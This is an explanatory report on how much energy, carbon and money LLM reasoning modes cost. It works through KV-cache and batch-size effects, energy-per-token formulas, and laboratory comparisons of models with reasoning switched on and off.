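# The energy, carbon and money cost of reasoning modes in large language models

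## What reasoning modes are and what it takes to serve them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. In a reasoning mode, the model writes out its working, which the user often never sees, before it writes the answer. The working improves answers to hard questions, but producing it takes electricity, time and money.

Sources differ widely on how much more electricity reasoning uses. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, measured an 8% increase on common-sense questions and a 97-fold increase for one model on one coding test. Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, reported on a comparison of 40 open models in which reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average. Other laboratory comparisons found increases of up to about 700-fold.

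All of these figures are reasoning multipliers, meaning the energy of a response with reasoning divided by the energy of a response without it. Much of the disagreement between them comes from differences in the denominator, and much of the rest comes from the questions used and how the machine was running.

### One request on its way through a server

Google's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Gemini models, gives the example request "solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0". The server first splits the request into tokens, the units of text that a model processes and generates. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and this request comes to about a dozen tokens.

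In the next step, prefill, the server runs all the prompt's tokens through the model at the same time and produces the first token of the response. Processing the tokens together keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. The server also stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again at each later step.

The rest is decode, in which the server produces tokens one at a time because each depends on all the tokens before it. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and the whole KV cache from memory, but it does rather little arithmetic with them. Jin and colleagues therefore describe prefill as limited by computing power and decode as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor. The cache grows with each token. For a fairly small model of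 7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues put it at about 258 megabytes after 7,845 tokens, the average number that the reasoning models in their tests wrote per question.

In one run that Google published, the equation took 1,525 tokens. Of these, 886 were reasoning tokens, which the model used to work out its answer. The other 639 made up the prompt and the visible answer, which solved the equation by three methods and got x = −2 each time.

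A busy server processes the equation in a batch with other requests. Once the weights have reached the processor, it can use them to compute the next token for every request in the batch. A larger batch size (the number of requests in progress at the same time) therefore spreads the energy of each fetch over more tokens. But each request needs its own KV cache, so a long piece of working takes up memory that other requests could have used.

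The user notices two delays. The time to first answer token is the wait between sending the request and seeing the answer begin, and the time between tokens sets the pace after that. Suppose the server needs 20 milliseconds per token. Without reasoning, the answer to the equation starts almost at once. With 886 reasoning tokens first, it starts after about 18 seconds and then proceeds at the same pace. A product can shorten this wait without reducing computation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 has been able since October to start answering before it finishes reasoning.

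### What sits on the bottom of the fraction

The multiplier for the same equation can be small or very large, depending on the length of the answer. If the model writes the same three-method answer without reasoning, and all tokens are counted equally, the multiplier is 1,525 divided by 639, or 2.4. If the answer is just "x = −2" in both modes, perhaps ten tokens, and reasoning mode adds the same 886 reasoning tokens before it, the multiplier is about 90.

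A model may still write out a step-by-step solution with reasoning turned off, as *HyperThink* (2026) points out. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared the two modes on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the model wrote 5,991 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 10,506 with it on, so turning reasoning on multiplied the energy per problem by only 1.76. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the factor was 1.21.

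The 8% figure from Jin and colleagues probably reflects the format of their common-sense tests more than anything about common sense. The tests were multiple-choice and called for a single output token, and a model that stops after one token has hardly reasoned. Jin and colleagues also compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with versions of the same size further trained to imitate a reasoning model, rather than turning reasoning on and off in one model.

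### Longer working, or more answers

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers a question. It takes two main forms. The model can write one longer chain of working, as with the equation, or the server can sample several complete answers to the same question and choose among them, by majority vote or with a program that scores them. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add a search over unfinished answers, in which the system scores partial attempts and extends the promising ones. They object to treating these methods as one interchangeable "budget", since the methods need different amounts of computation and fail in different ways.

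A longer chain has to be decoded one step at a time. Sampled answers can run side by side in one batch, so the wait barely grows, and energy use often grows by a smaller factor than the number of samples. When Jin and colleagues sampled five answers per question, energy rose 2.63-fold on mathematics and 2.01-fold on code. It rose 4.69-fold on the common-sense tests, where they repeated the prefill five times and had almost no decoding to share. On the harder material, reasoning tokens used more energy than sampling did, at 3.66 times the baseline on mathematics and 10.4 times on code.

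They also bought far more accuracy. Majority voting helps only a model that is usually right already. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, then the chance that a vote of five comes out right is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68% when p = 0.6, but when p = 0.4 it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32% while using several times the energy. A real model's wrong answers are usually more varied than in this example, which makes voting less harmful, but Jin and colleagues found that it brought little gain in practice.

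Longer reasoning can even save energy if the alternative is a bigger model. On MATH-500, the smallest reasoning model Jin and colleagues tested (1.5 billion parameters) solved 83.2% of the problems using 135 watt-hours. The largest ordinary model (32 billion parameters) solved 45.7% using 425 watt-hours, so the reasoning model's energy multiplier relative to it is about 0.3.

### From a prompting technique to a standard setting

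In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that models did better on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps, a technique they named chain-of-thought prompting. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to write a long chain of working before each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with R1 in 2025 and published the weights, so outsiders could run the model and measure it. Alibaba's Qwen3 then put thinking and non-thinking modes into one model, and by late 2026, according to *Exstill* (2026), the strongest open models were reasoning by default. Turning reasoning on raises the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on a test of graduate-level science from 41.7 to 55.9.

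Companies now let customers choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers developers effort levels from "none" to "max", though some models support only a few of them. It also has a separate "pro" mode that does more work per answer and charges for all of it. The levels in Anthropic's *Effort* run from "low" to "max", and those in Google's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its developer guide, run from "minimal" to "xhigh". Some smaller models still let developers turn reasoning off, but the strongest ones increasingly do not. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject a request for "none", and several rivals have no such setting.

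| Model | Company | Least reasoning a developer can request | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | low | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | low | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | low | medium |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | off | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | low | high |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | low | medium |

People who use a chatbot see a simpler version of the same control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, with the upper levels available only on more expensive subscriptions. The choice can also be automatic. GPT-5 sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes Claude models that may skip reasoning on simple queries at medium effort. OpenAI removed automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers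 in September 2026.

These controls make energy comparisons harder. If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, researchers can only compare high effort with low, which gives a smaller ratio. In Metz and Bass's example, OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 8,504 watt-hours on 1,000 prompts at high effort and 5,313 at low effort, a ratio of 1.6. Levels with the same name also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares models from several providers and warns that their token caps, effort tiers and on/off flags trigger amounts of computation that are not fully comparable. Levels can also change between one company's models. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model rather than a strict token budget, and it recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

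### Units and boundaries

A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy the same device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Metz and Bass report that a slimmed-down DeepSeek-R1 used 50 Wh to answer 1,000 prompts with reasoning off, as much as a 50-watt light bulb uses in an hour. With reasoning on, it used 7,626 Wh, or about 7.6 Wh per prompt.

Providers usually charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although users cannot see them, and says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At an example price of $10 per million, the 886 reasoning tokens for the quadratic equation would cost just under a cent. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the user can be charged without receiving an answer.

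An energy figure also needs a measurement boundary, which states what the figure includes. AI Energy Score, a project that ranks models by efficiency, counts only the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and standardises on Nvidia's H100. A wider boundary includes the rest of the server. In the Blackwell measurements, the GPU used 58.8% of the system's energy, so a token that used 17.5 joules at the GPU used 29.8 joules across the whole system. An analyst can also include machines kept idle in case demand rises, or the manufacture of the hardware. Cooling and power conversion are usually included through power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses another 0.2 Wh for every watt-hour of computing.

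### The multiplication behind every estimate

One product ties these quantities together:

**footprint = requests × tokens per request × energy per token × overhead × carbon per unit of electricity**

The first three factors give the energy the machines use. Overhead covers whatever the per-token figure leaves out, such as cooling, and the last factor converts electricity into emissions.

With reasoning on, each of the AIME problems takes 10,506 tokens at 29.8 joules per token, which comes to 313 kilojoules, or 87 Wh. Assuming a PUE of 1.2 and a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, both round numbers chosen for illustration, each problem accounts for 104 Wh and 42 grams. With reasoning off, the same calculation gives 59 Wh and 24 grams. The ratio stays at 1.76 because the PUE and the grid's carbon intensity multiply both sides equally. Counting only the GPU would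 hardly change the ratio either, so a narrow measurement boundary can make the absolute figure far too low while barely affecting the multiplier.

These are large amounts for a single answer. Thirty tokens at that rate would use 0.24 Wh, which Metz and Bass report as Google's estimate for a median text prompt to Gemini. Energy per token evidently varies greatly with the model, the machine and how an operator runs them, so a figure from one setup does not carry over to another.

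Reasoning directly increases the number of tokens per request. It can also raise the energy per token, because a longer text enlarges the KV cache and leaves room for fewer requests in the batch, although energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two modes in the AIME test. Overhead depends on the data center, and carbon intensity depends on the grid. The number of requests depends on users, who may well send more or harder ones if the answers improve.

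## Why long reasoning raises the energy of each token as well as their number

An operator can work out the energy of a token from two readings on a running server:

**energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second**

A chip that draws 1,000 watts while producing 5,000 tokens per second uses 0.2 joules per token. If its output drops to 2,500 tokens per second at the same power, each token takes 0.4 joules. Long reasoning has a similar effect because throughput falls sharply as answers lengthen, while power falls much less.

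*The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s, using published power measurements and a model of how fast the chips can work rather than new experiments. With 512 requests in progress, each about 2,000 tokens long, a chip draws 598 watts. With eight requests of about 128,000 tokens, which fill the same memory, it draws 369 watts. Tokens per joule fall by a factor of 40, although power falls by only 38%. An H100 draws about 300 watts even when serving one request, so a small batch still uses a lot of power.

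Chen and colleagues state as a law that tokens per joule halve each time the context doubles. Their figures follow it closely up to about 16,000 tokens. Beyond that, the drop in power starts to matter, and the last doubling cuts tokens per joule by 41% rather than 50%.

### What the chip reads at each step

Each decode step has to wait for the model's weights, which the chip reads once for the whole batch, and for every request's own KV cache. Shared out over the tokens produced, this reading comes to

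**bytes read per token = W ÷ B + k × L**

where W is the size of the weights, B is the batch size, k is the KV cache for one token of text, and L is the average length of the text so far. Dividing by the memory bandwidth gives the least time per token, and multiplying that by power gives energy.

Long answers increase both terms of the energy per token. The cache term grows with the sequence length L. The weight term grows because longer caches take up more memory, so fewer sequences fit in a batch. With a smaller batch size B, the energy used to read the weights is divided among fewer tokens.

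Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, checked this sum against hardware counters for three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On Nvidia's GH200 chip, the bytes actually read from memory differed from the sum by less than 0.2% on average. They then fitted an energy formula to each model and chip. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the newer GB300 it is

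**joules per token = 0.017 + 0.116 × GB of weights + 0.193 × GB of cache + 199 × seconds**

with every quantity counted per token. A gigabyte of cache takes more energy than a gigabyte of weights, and each second that passes costs energy whatever the chip is doing. The formulas came within 3.73% of the measured average in every condition held back from the fitting. On the GB300, leaving out time raised the worst error for each model to between 28% and 35%, and leaving out the bytes raised it to between 11% and 29%. Niu and colleagues fitted the formulas to batches of at most 32, however, and used the observed time per token rather than predicting it.

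*TokenJoule* (2026), a more detailed model by Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, counts the operations in each part of the chip, multiplies each count by a known energy per operation, and adds the chip's idle power multiplied by the running time. On the older A100, reading one byte from main memory takes as much energy as about 150 arithmetic operations. The model's predictions for answering on a single A100 were off by 3.4% on average, without any fitting to language-model measurements. Karfakis and colleagues warn against estimating energy by multiplying running time by one average power figure, because A100 runs of nearly equal duration differed by up to 6.6-fold in energy. Those runs included both training and answering, so they differed from one another more than short and long answers from one model do.

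### A worked example with Qwen 3 32B

Qwen 3 32B is a dense model, meaning that every weight takes part in producing every token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 64 layers and 8 KV heads, the parts of each layer whose results go into the cache. Each head stores two lists of 128 numbers per token, a key and a value, as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) records. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes

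2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB

The weight files that Qwen publishes total 65.5 GB. Nvidia's B200 has 180 GB of memory, which leaves 114.5 GB for caches.

The table covers two cases, one where every answer is 600 tokens long and one where every answer is 7,000, and leaves out the prompts. A busy server replaces each finished request with a new one, so at any moment the requests are at different stages and their answers are half written on average. The table uses Nvidia's figure of 8 terabytes per second for the chip's bandwidth, and Lenovo Press's figures of 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and a 1,000-watt limit for the same chip.

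| | 600-token answers | 7,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cache per request | 0.079 GB | 0.92 GB |
| Requests that fit beside the weights | 1,456 | 124 |
| Memory read per token | 0.12 GB | 1.45 GB |
| Least time per token for reading | 0.015 ms | 0.181 ms |
| Least time per token for arithmetic | 0.029 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Least energy per token at 1,000 W | 0.029 J | 0.18 J |

A chip with 192 GB would hold 137 of the long answers instead of 124.

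In both columns of the table, the memory is full and each step reads nearly all of it, which takes about 22 milliseconds. One pass over the memory produces 1,456 tokens with short answers and 124 with long ones. With short answers, so many tokens share each pass that arithmetic becomes the limit, and the memory is busy only about half the time. With long answers, the memory is busy throughout and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. The chip is working at one of its limits either way, so the table assumes the same 1,000 watts for both. A long answer also stays in the batch for 7,000 steps, or at least 157 seconds, and uses 1/124 of the chip's energy over that time. That comes to about 1,270 joules, compared with 18 for a short answer.

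Holding the batch at 124 for both answer lengths separates the effect of cache length from that of batch size. A token of a short answer would then need at least 0.076 joules. A token of a long answer would need 2.4 times as much, 0.18 joules, because the model reads a longer cache. If short answers filled the memory instead, the larger batch would cut their energy per token 2.6-fold, from 0.076 to 0.029 joules.

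These figures are lower bounds, and the ratio between them overstates how much more energy a long answer uses than a short one. The bounds for whole answers differ 72-fold, but Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go*, measured a 23-fold difference for this model on one B200, with 0.15 joules per token for short answers and 0.31 for long ones. The short-answer bound is much further below actual energy use because it assumes an enormous batch and a chip doing arithmetic at its advertised peak.

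A chip limited by memory may draw less than 1,000 watts, which would lower the estimate. Nearly every other factor the estimate omits would raise it. Real bandwidth is lower than advertised, the serving software takes up some of the memory, and a company that promises quick responses may have to keep batches small. The GPU also wastes power whenever it waits for the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* puts the total draw at roughly 1,700 watts per chip, including supporting equipment, which would add 70% to the bottom row of the table. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that even well-tuned software only came within 26.6% of the theoretical ideal, on simulated workloads with no users waiting.

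When a chip serves only one request, the length of the answer barely affects the energy per token. The chip reads all 65.5 GB of weights for each token, which takes about 8 joules, and going from 600 to 7,000 tokens adds only 1.3% to the data read per token. This probably explains why energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between modes in the AIME test on Blackwell chips. The GPUs in that test used 17.5 joules per token, so few requests can have been sharing the machine.

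### Why total energy can grow with the square of length

To generate each token, the model reads a cache of the tokens before it, so the seven-thousandth token of an answer requires reading about seven times as much as the thousandth. Over an answer of n tokens, the cache reading adds up to about k × n² ÷ 2, where k is the cache size per token. For Qwen 3 32B, that is 47 GB for a 600-token answer and 6.4 terabytes for a 7,000-token one. The longer answer has 11.7 times as many tokens but requires 136 times as much cache reading.

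Estimates based on mean answer length understate the energy used to read the cache when lengths vary. If half of a server's answers run to 2,000 tokens and half to 12,000, the mean is 7,000, but the server reads 51% more from the cache than if every answer were 7,000 tokens long.

Weight reading and the arithmetic done with the weights grow only in proportion to the number of tokens at a given batch size, so total energy grows faster than length but more slowly than its square. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula of this kind and fitted it to 13 dense models on H100s. With p tokens in the prompt and n in the answer,

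**energy = a × p + b × (p × n + n² ÷ 2) + c × n**

where a, b and c depend on the model's dimensions. Its average error was 12%, or 13% for models left out of the fitting. Straight-line formulas missed by 38% on average, even when fitted to each model separately. Adding only the product of prompt and answer length cut this to 20%, and an earlier formula that also included squared lengths brought it below 2%.

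Dividing by n shows that energy per token first falls with length, as the energy used to process the prompt is spread over more tokens, and then rises as the cache grows. In the measurements, efficiency generally peaked with 64-token prompts and answers of 128 to 256 tokens. Reasoning outputs are far longer than that. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that accuracy per joule is highest at an intermediate reasoning budget, because beyond it energy rises faster than accuracy. Their measurements stopped at answers of 4,096 tokens, so applying the results to longer chains is extrapolation. They also kept the server's batch settings fixed, and the formula has no term for batch size.

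Fernandez and colleagues tested answers of up to about 4,000 tokens and found that decode energy rose linearly with length. At those lengths, and in small batches, the part that grows with the square of the length can be too small to notice. In the Qwen example, cache reading exceeds weight reading only when more than 71 of the 7,000-token requests share the chip. With 600-token requests, it would take 833.

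Because cache reading grows with the square of a chain's length, several sampled answers use less energy than one chain with the same total number of tokens. Ten answers of 700 tokens need 0.64 terabytes of cache reading, a tenth of the 6.4 terabytes needed for one 7,000-token chain. Run in parallel, the ten answers reach the same peak memory use as the long chain, but they finish in a tenth as many steps. If the server is otherwise idle, they also share each reading of the weights. The samples can also share one copy of the prompt's cache, a saving that *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes in its calculations. Both approaches need the same amount of arithmetic with the weights, and Jin and colleagues' tests showed that extra answers may not improve accuracy as much as a longer chain does.

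Sadhukhan and colleagues also argue that small models are less efficient at long reasoning than their size suggests. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 GB. In their calculations for AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter model beats the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones with the same computing resources, even at low accuracy. This runs counter to Jin and colleagues' example of a small reasoning model using less energy than a large ordinary one, though Sadhukhan and colleagues compare reasoning models only with one another. They also assume batches so large that reading the weights can be ignored. With 124 long answers on a B200, the weights still make up 37% of the bytes read.

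### Changing the model

Most recent models store much less cache than older designs. Qwen 3 32B has 64 query heads, which look up information in the earlier text, and every eight of them share one KV head. If each query head had its own, the cache would be eight times as large, only 15 long answers would fit on the chip, and the energy floor would rise from 0.18 to about 1.5 joules per token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores compressed keys and values. It reduces memory reads by a constant factor, so the total still grows with the square of length.

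Hybrid models go further by using full attention in only some layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes two such designs, each with one full-attention layer in every four. In Qwen3.5 the other three layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. In OLMo3 those layers attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens, which saves nothing on a 600-token answer. If Qwen 3 32B used full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, and the fixed-size summaries took negligible space, about 500 long answers would fit and the floor would drop to 0.045 joules per token.

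A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, choosing 8 of 128 experts in each layer. This reduces the arithmetic for each token, but in a large batch it reduces the reading of weights from memory much less, because different tokens need different experts. If experts were chosen evenly at random, a single token would use 6% of the experts in a layer, while a batch of 32 tokens would use 87%.

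Chen and colleagues calculate that this model produces about five times as many tokens per joule as the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama. They assume that each step reads only 22 billion parameters, although a batch of 24 requests would usually need more. They also leave out the time needed to send tokens to experts on other chips, and estimate that adding 10 milliseconds per step for this would cut the advantage to about 1.5-fold. Measured gains also depend on the comparison. Chung and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense Qwen 3 32B. Fernandez and colleagues found that another mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than a dense model of about the same active size.

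### Changing how the server runs

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of bytes to read, but converting between formats takes extra work. In Chung and colleagues' tests, 8-bit models used a median of 30% more energy in batches of 8 to 16 requests and 11% less in batches of 65 to 256.

Adding chips can also save energy if a lack of memory kept the batch small. Going from one H100 to two raised the maximum number of requests that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could serve at once from 64 to 2,048, and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%. Similarly, Karfakis and colleagues calculate that doubling an A100's memory, bandwidth or arithmetic speed saves at most 6% if the operator changes nothing else, but up to 31% if the operator also chooses new batch sizes and a new division of work between chips.

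In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Correct guesses let one reading of the weights and the request's cache yield several tokens, but the work of checking wrong guesses is wasted. Fernandez and colleagues measured an energy saving of up to 29% in small batches and a 26% increase at a batch size of 128, where the chip had little arithmetic capacity to spare. Long reasoning may suit the technique better than the result at 128 suggests, because in the Qwen example a step for 124 long answers needs about 4 milliseconds of arithmetic and 22 of reading, which leaves plenty of arithmetic capacity for checking guesses.

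An operator can also keep short and long requests on separate machines. Chen and colleagues calculate that this produces about 2.5 times as many tokens per joule as a fleet in which every machine reserves room for 64,000 tokens per request. The gain would be smaller with software such as vLLM, which allocates cache memory in small blocks as the text grows.

Other systems split the work by stage, with prefill on one group of machines and decode on another. Each group can then use the chips and batch sizes that suit it, and long prompts no longer interrupt answers in progress. However, the prompt's cache has to be sent over the network, and for Qwen 3 32B a 10,000-token prompt has a 2.6 GB cache. The split does not reduce the bytes read for each new token, so it helps little with a short question that needs a long chain of reasoning. Prefill for a 100-token question takes about 3 joules at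 the chip's peak speed, compared with about 1,270 joules for the 7,000-token answer.

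## Laboratory measurements with reasoning switched on and off

The largest measured multipliers come from the second version of AI Energy Score, which Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce released in December 2025. They ran 40 open models on the same hardware and recorded how much energy each used to answer 1,000 prompts. On average, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy as a mixed group of models that cannot reason and models with reasoning turned off.

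Increases within a single model were much larger. Metz and Bass reported that Microsoft's Phi 4 used 18 Wh with reasoning off and 9,462 Wh with it on. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov put that ratio at 514, and found ratios of 154 for the slimmed-down DeepSeek-R1 and 697 for a third model. The 30-fold figure is evidently the ratio between the average energy use of two groups of models, not an average of ratios like these. The groups contain different models, and a large model that never reasons raises the non-reasoning average, which lowers the ratio.

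The published average has also changed. Metz and Bass gave it as 100 times in the story Bloomberg published on 4 December, which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted, but the version Fortune (2025) carried a day later has 30. Both versions use the word "power" for what is actually energy. Jin and colleagues measured slightly less power with reasoning than without, but the chip runs for longer.

### A baseline of about ten tokens

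AI Energy Score requires each model to process a set of 1,000 prompts ten times, one prompt at a time, and the score is the average of the ten runs. Its standard text set draws equally on Wikipedia articles, crawled web pages and chatbot conversations, with prompts averaging 369 tokens. According to Fortune, the prompts for the reasoning comparison ranged from simple factual questions to mathematics.

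According to its PyPI download page, the project's measuring software, *AI Energy Benchmarks*, can either load a model directly with PyTorch, a general-purpose library, or send prompts to vLLM, which companies use to serve models to customers. Its developers recommend PyTorch for comparing models and warn that results from the two methods are not comparable.

A batch size of one is far from normal operation. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that tests outside production conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. This affects measurements both with and without reasoning, so it distorts the watt-hours more than the multiplier. If anything, testing at a batch size of one makes the multiplier too small, because long answers noticeably raise the energy per token only on a busy server.

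The length of the non-reasoning answers matters far more. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov found that models wrote 300 to 800 times as many tokens with reasoning on. In one run from the project's first version, whose settings are on Hugging Face, the software made the model write exactly ten tokens per prompt. If the second version kept that limit for non-reasoning answers, the reasoning runs produced 3,000 to 8,000 tokens per prompt. That would be normal, since the reasoning models that Jin and colleagues tested averaged 7,845. If the non-reasoning answers had instead been an ordinary 300 tokens long, the reasoning runs would have produced 90,000 to 240,000 tokens per prompt, which is hardly believable for simple factual questions. The non-reasoning answers were therefore probably still about ten tokens long, or seven words.

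Users who turn reasoning off get complete answers, not ones that stop after seven words. The same reasoning runs would give multipliers of roughly 10 to 27 if compared with complete answers of 300 tokens, and about 2 to 5 if compared with the 1,488 tokens that the model in *Where Does the Energy Go?* wrote on MATH-500 with reasoning off.

The energy ratios are mostly lower than the token ratios, probably because even a ten-token answer requires the model to read the whole prompt. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured this effect with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia's H200, processing 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens at a time. Raising the answer length from 10 to 512 tokens multiplied the output by 51 but the energy only by 5, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. They describe the energy of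 a batch as

**energy = fixed energy + number of steps × energy per step**

The two measurements imply a fixed energy use of about 1,100 joules, plus 9.4 joules for each step that adds one token to all 16 answers. The fixed part accounts for 92% of the energy when each answer is ten tokens long and 18% when each is 512.

In the same test, energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, although each request used five times as much energy. In *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026), Wilhelm and colleagues argue for energy per token as a standard measure, counting tokens in both the prompt and the answer. This measure suits comparisons between machines or models doing the same work, but it is misleading for reasoning because a model that generates thousands of tokens on an easy question can look more efficient than one that answers at once.

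### High effort against low effort

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no setting without reasoning, so Luccioni and Gamazaychikov compared high effort with low. The 20-billion-parameter model used 4.8 times as much energy at high effort as at low, and the 120-billion-parameter model used 1.6 times as much. Even at low effort, the larger model used 5.3 Wh per prompt, about 100 times as much as the DeepSeek model used with reasoning off. The effort ratios therefore show only how much energy a user can save by lowering the effort setting.

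An earlier test of the same models shows that absolute energy figures depend heavily on the setup. Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (August 2025) measured energy use over 100 prompts on a machine with eight A100s, with answers fixed at 25, 50 or 100 tokens. The larger gpt-oss model used 8.31 Wh for 100 tokens. In the December test, on H100s, it used 8.5 Wh for a complete answer at high effort. If those answers averaged 3,000 tokens, the energy per token was about 30 times lower. This is probably because the August test kept all eight chips powered for short answers, though the two tests may also have counted different parts of the machine.

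The fixed lengths in the August test are still useful for measuring how energy grows with length in a given setup. Going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplied the smaller gpt-oss model's energy by 4.1, from 0.49 to 2.02 Wh, but only roughly doubled Phi-4's, from 4.03 to 7.93 Wh. Two models that write equally long chains of reasoning can therefore have different energy multipliers.

### Complete answers on both sides

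Dauner and Socher (2025), in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, put 1,000 questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended, to 14 open models. They reported emissions rather than energy, but used the same carbon intensity throughout, so the ratios are the same for both. Turning reasoning on multiplied the emissions of Deep Cogito's models by about four to seven. For the 8-billion-parameter version, total emissions for all the questions rose from about 56 grams to 372 grams.

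The type of question mattered nearly as much. Averaged over all the models, the open-ended questions produced 346 grams and the multiple-choice ones 110.

Dauner and Socher also found that higher emissions did not always bring higher accuracy. The smallest model emitted less than 30 grams but answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. The 70-billion-parameter Cogito model with reasoning on had the highest accuracy, 84.9%. It emitted 34% less than a DeepSeek-R1 model that scored 78.9%. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so the difference in emissions probably comes mainly from how much text each generates.

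The table sets these results beside those from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Answer on the cheaper side | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score, three models | probably about 10 tokens | 154, 514 and 697 |
| Jin and colleagues, code | typically around 200 tokens | 10.4 |
| Dauner and Socher, Cogito 8B | half multiple-choice, half open-ended | 6.6 |
| AI Energy Score, gpt-oss-20b | complete answer with low-effort reasoning | 4.8 |
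| Jin and colleagues, mathematics | typically around 200 tokens | 3.66 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?*, AIME | 5,991 tokens | 1.76 |
| AI Energy Score, gpt-oss-120b | complete answer with low-effort reasoning | 1.6 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?*, MATH-500 | 1,488 tokens | 1.21 |
| Jin and colleagues, common sense | a single token, in both modes | 1.08 |

Multipliers above about 10 appear only when the lower-energy side writes very little, except in the last row, where the test format cut off the reasoning as well. The two results from *Where Does the Energy Go?* use the newest model in the table, Qwen3.8-27B, which works through problems at length even with reasoning turned off. For such models, the switch may change energy use by less than a factor of two. The test did not report accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra energy produced better answers.

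### What the energy buys

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy as well as energy. They tested pairs of ordinary and reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on twelve tests, four each for mathematics, code and common sense. The models ran on A100 GPUs in batches of 16, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the researchers counted only the energy the GPUs used.

On the mathematics tests, reasoning raised the accuracy of the smallest model by 34.3 percentage points. Moving from the smallest ordinary model to the 7-billion-parameter one used similar energy per question but raised accuracy by only 4.8 points. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit on output length in ten steps, the ordinary models levelled off at 48.3% on MATH-500 and 23.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the reasoning models reached 89.8% and 72.1%.

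For code, whether it was better to use a larger model or add reasoning depended on the accuracy required. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 points higher than the smallest one and used 40% less energy. Adding reasoning to the smallest model raised its score by 17.3 points but used 57% more energy. At higher accuracy, adding reasoning was more efficient. Jin and colleagues calculated a gain of 28.1 points per watt-hour for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, against 20.7 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter one.

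Reasoning did not improve scores on common-sense tests. The smallest ordinary model scored higher than the reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues say this is because such tests mostly measure recall of facts. The single-token answers may also have contributed.

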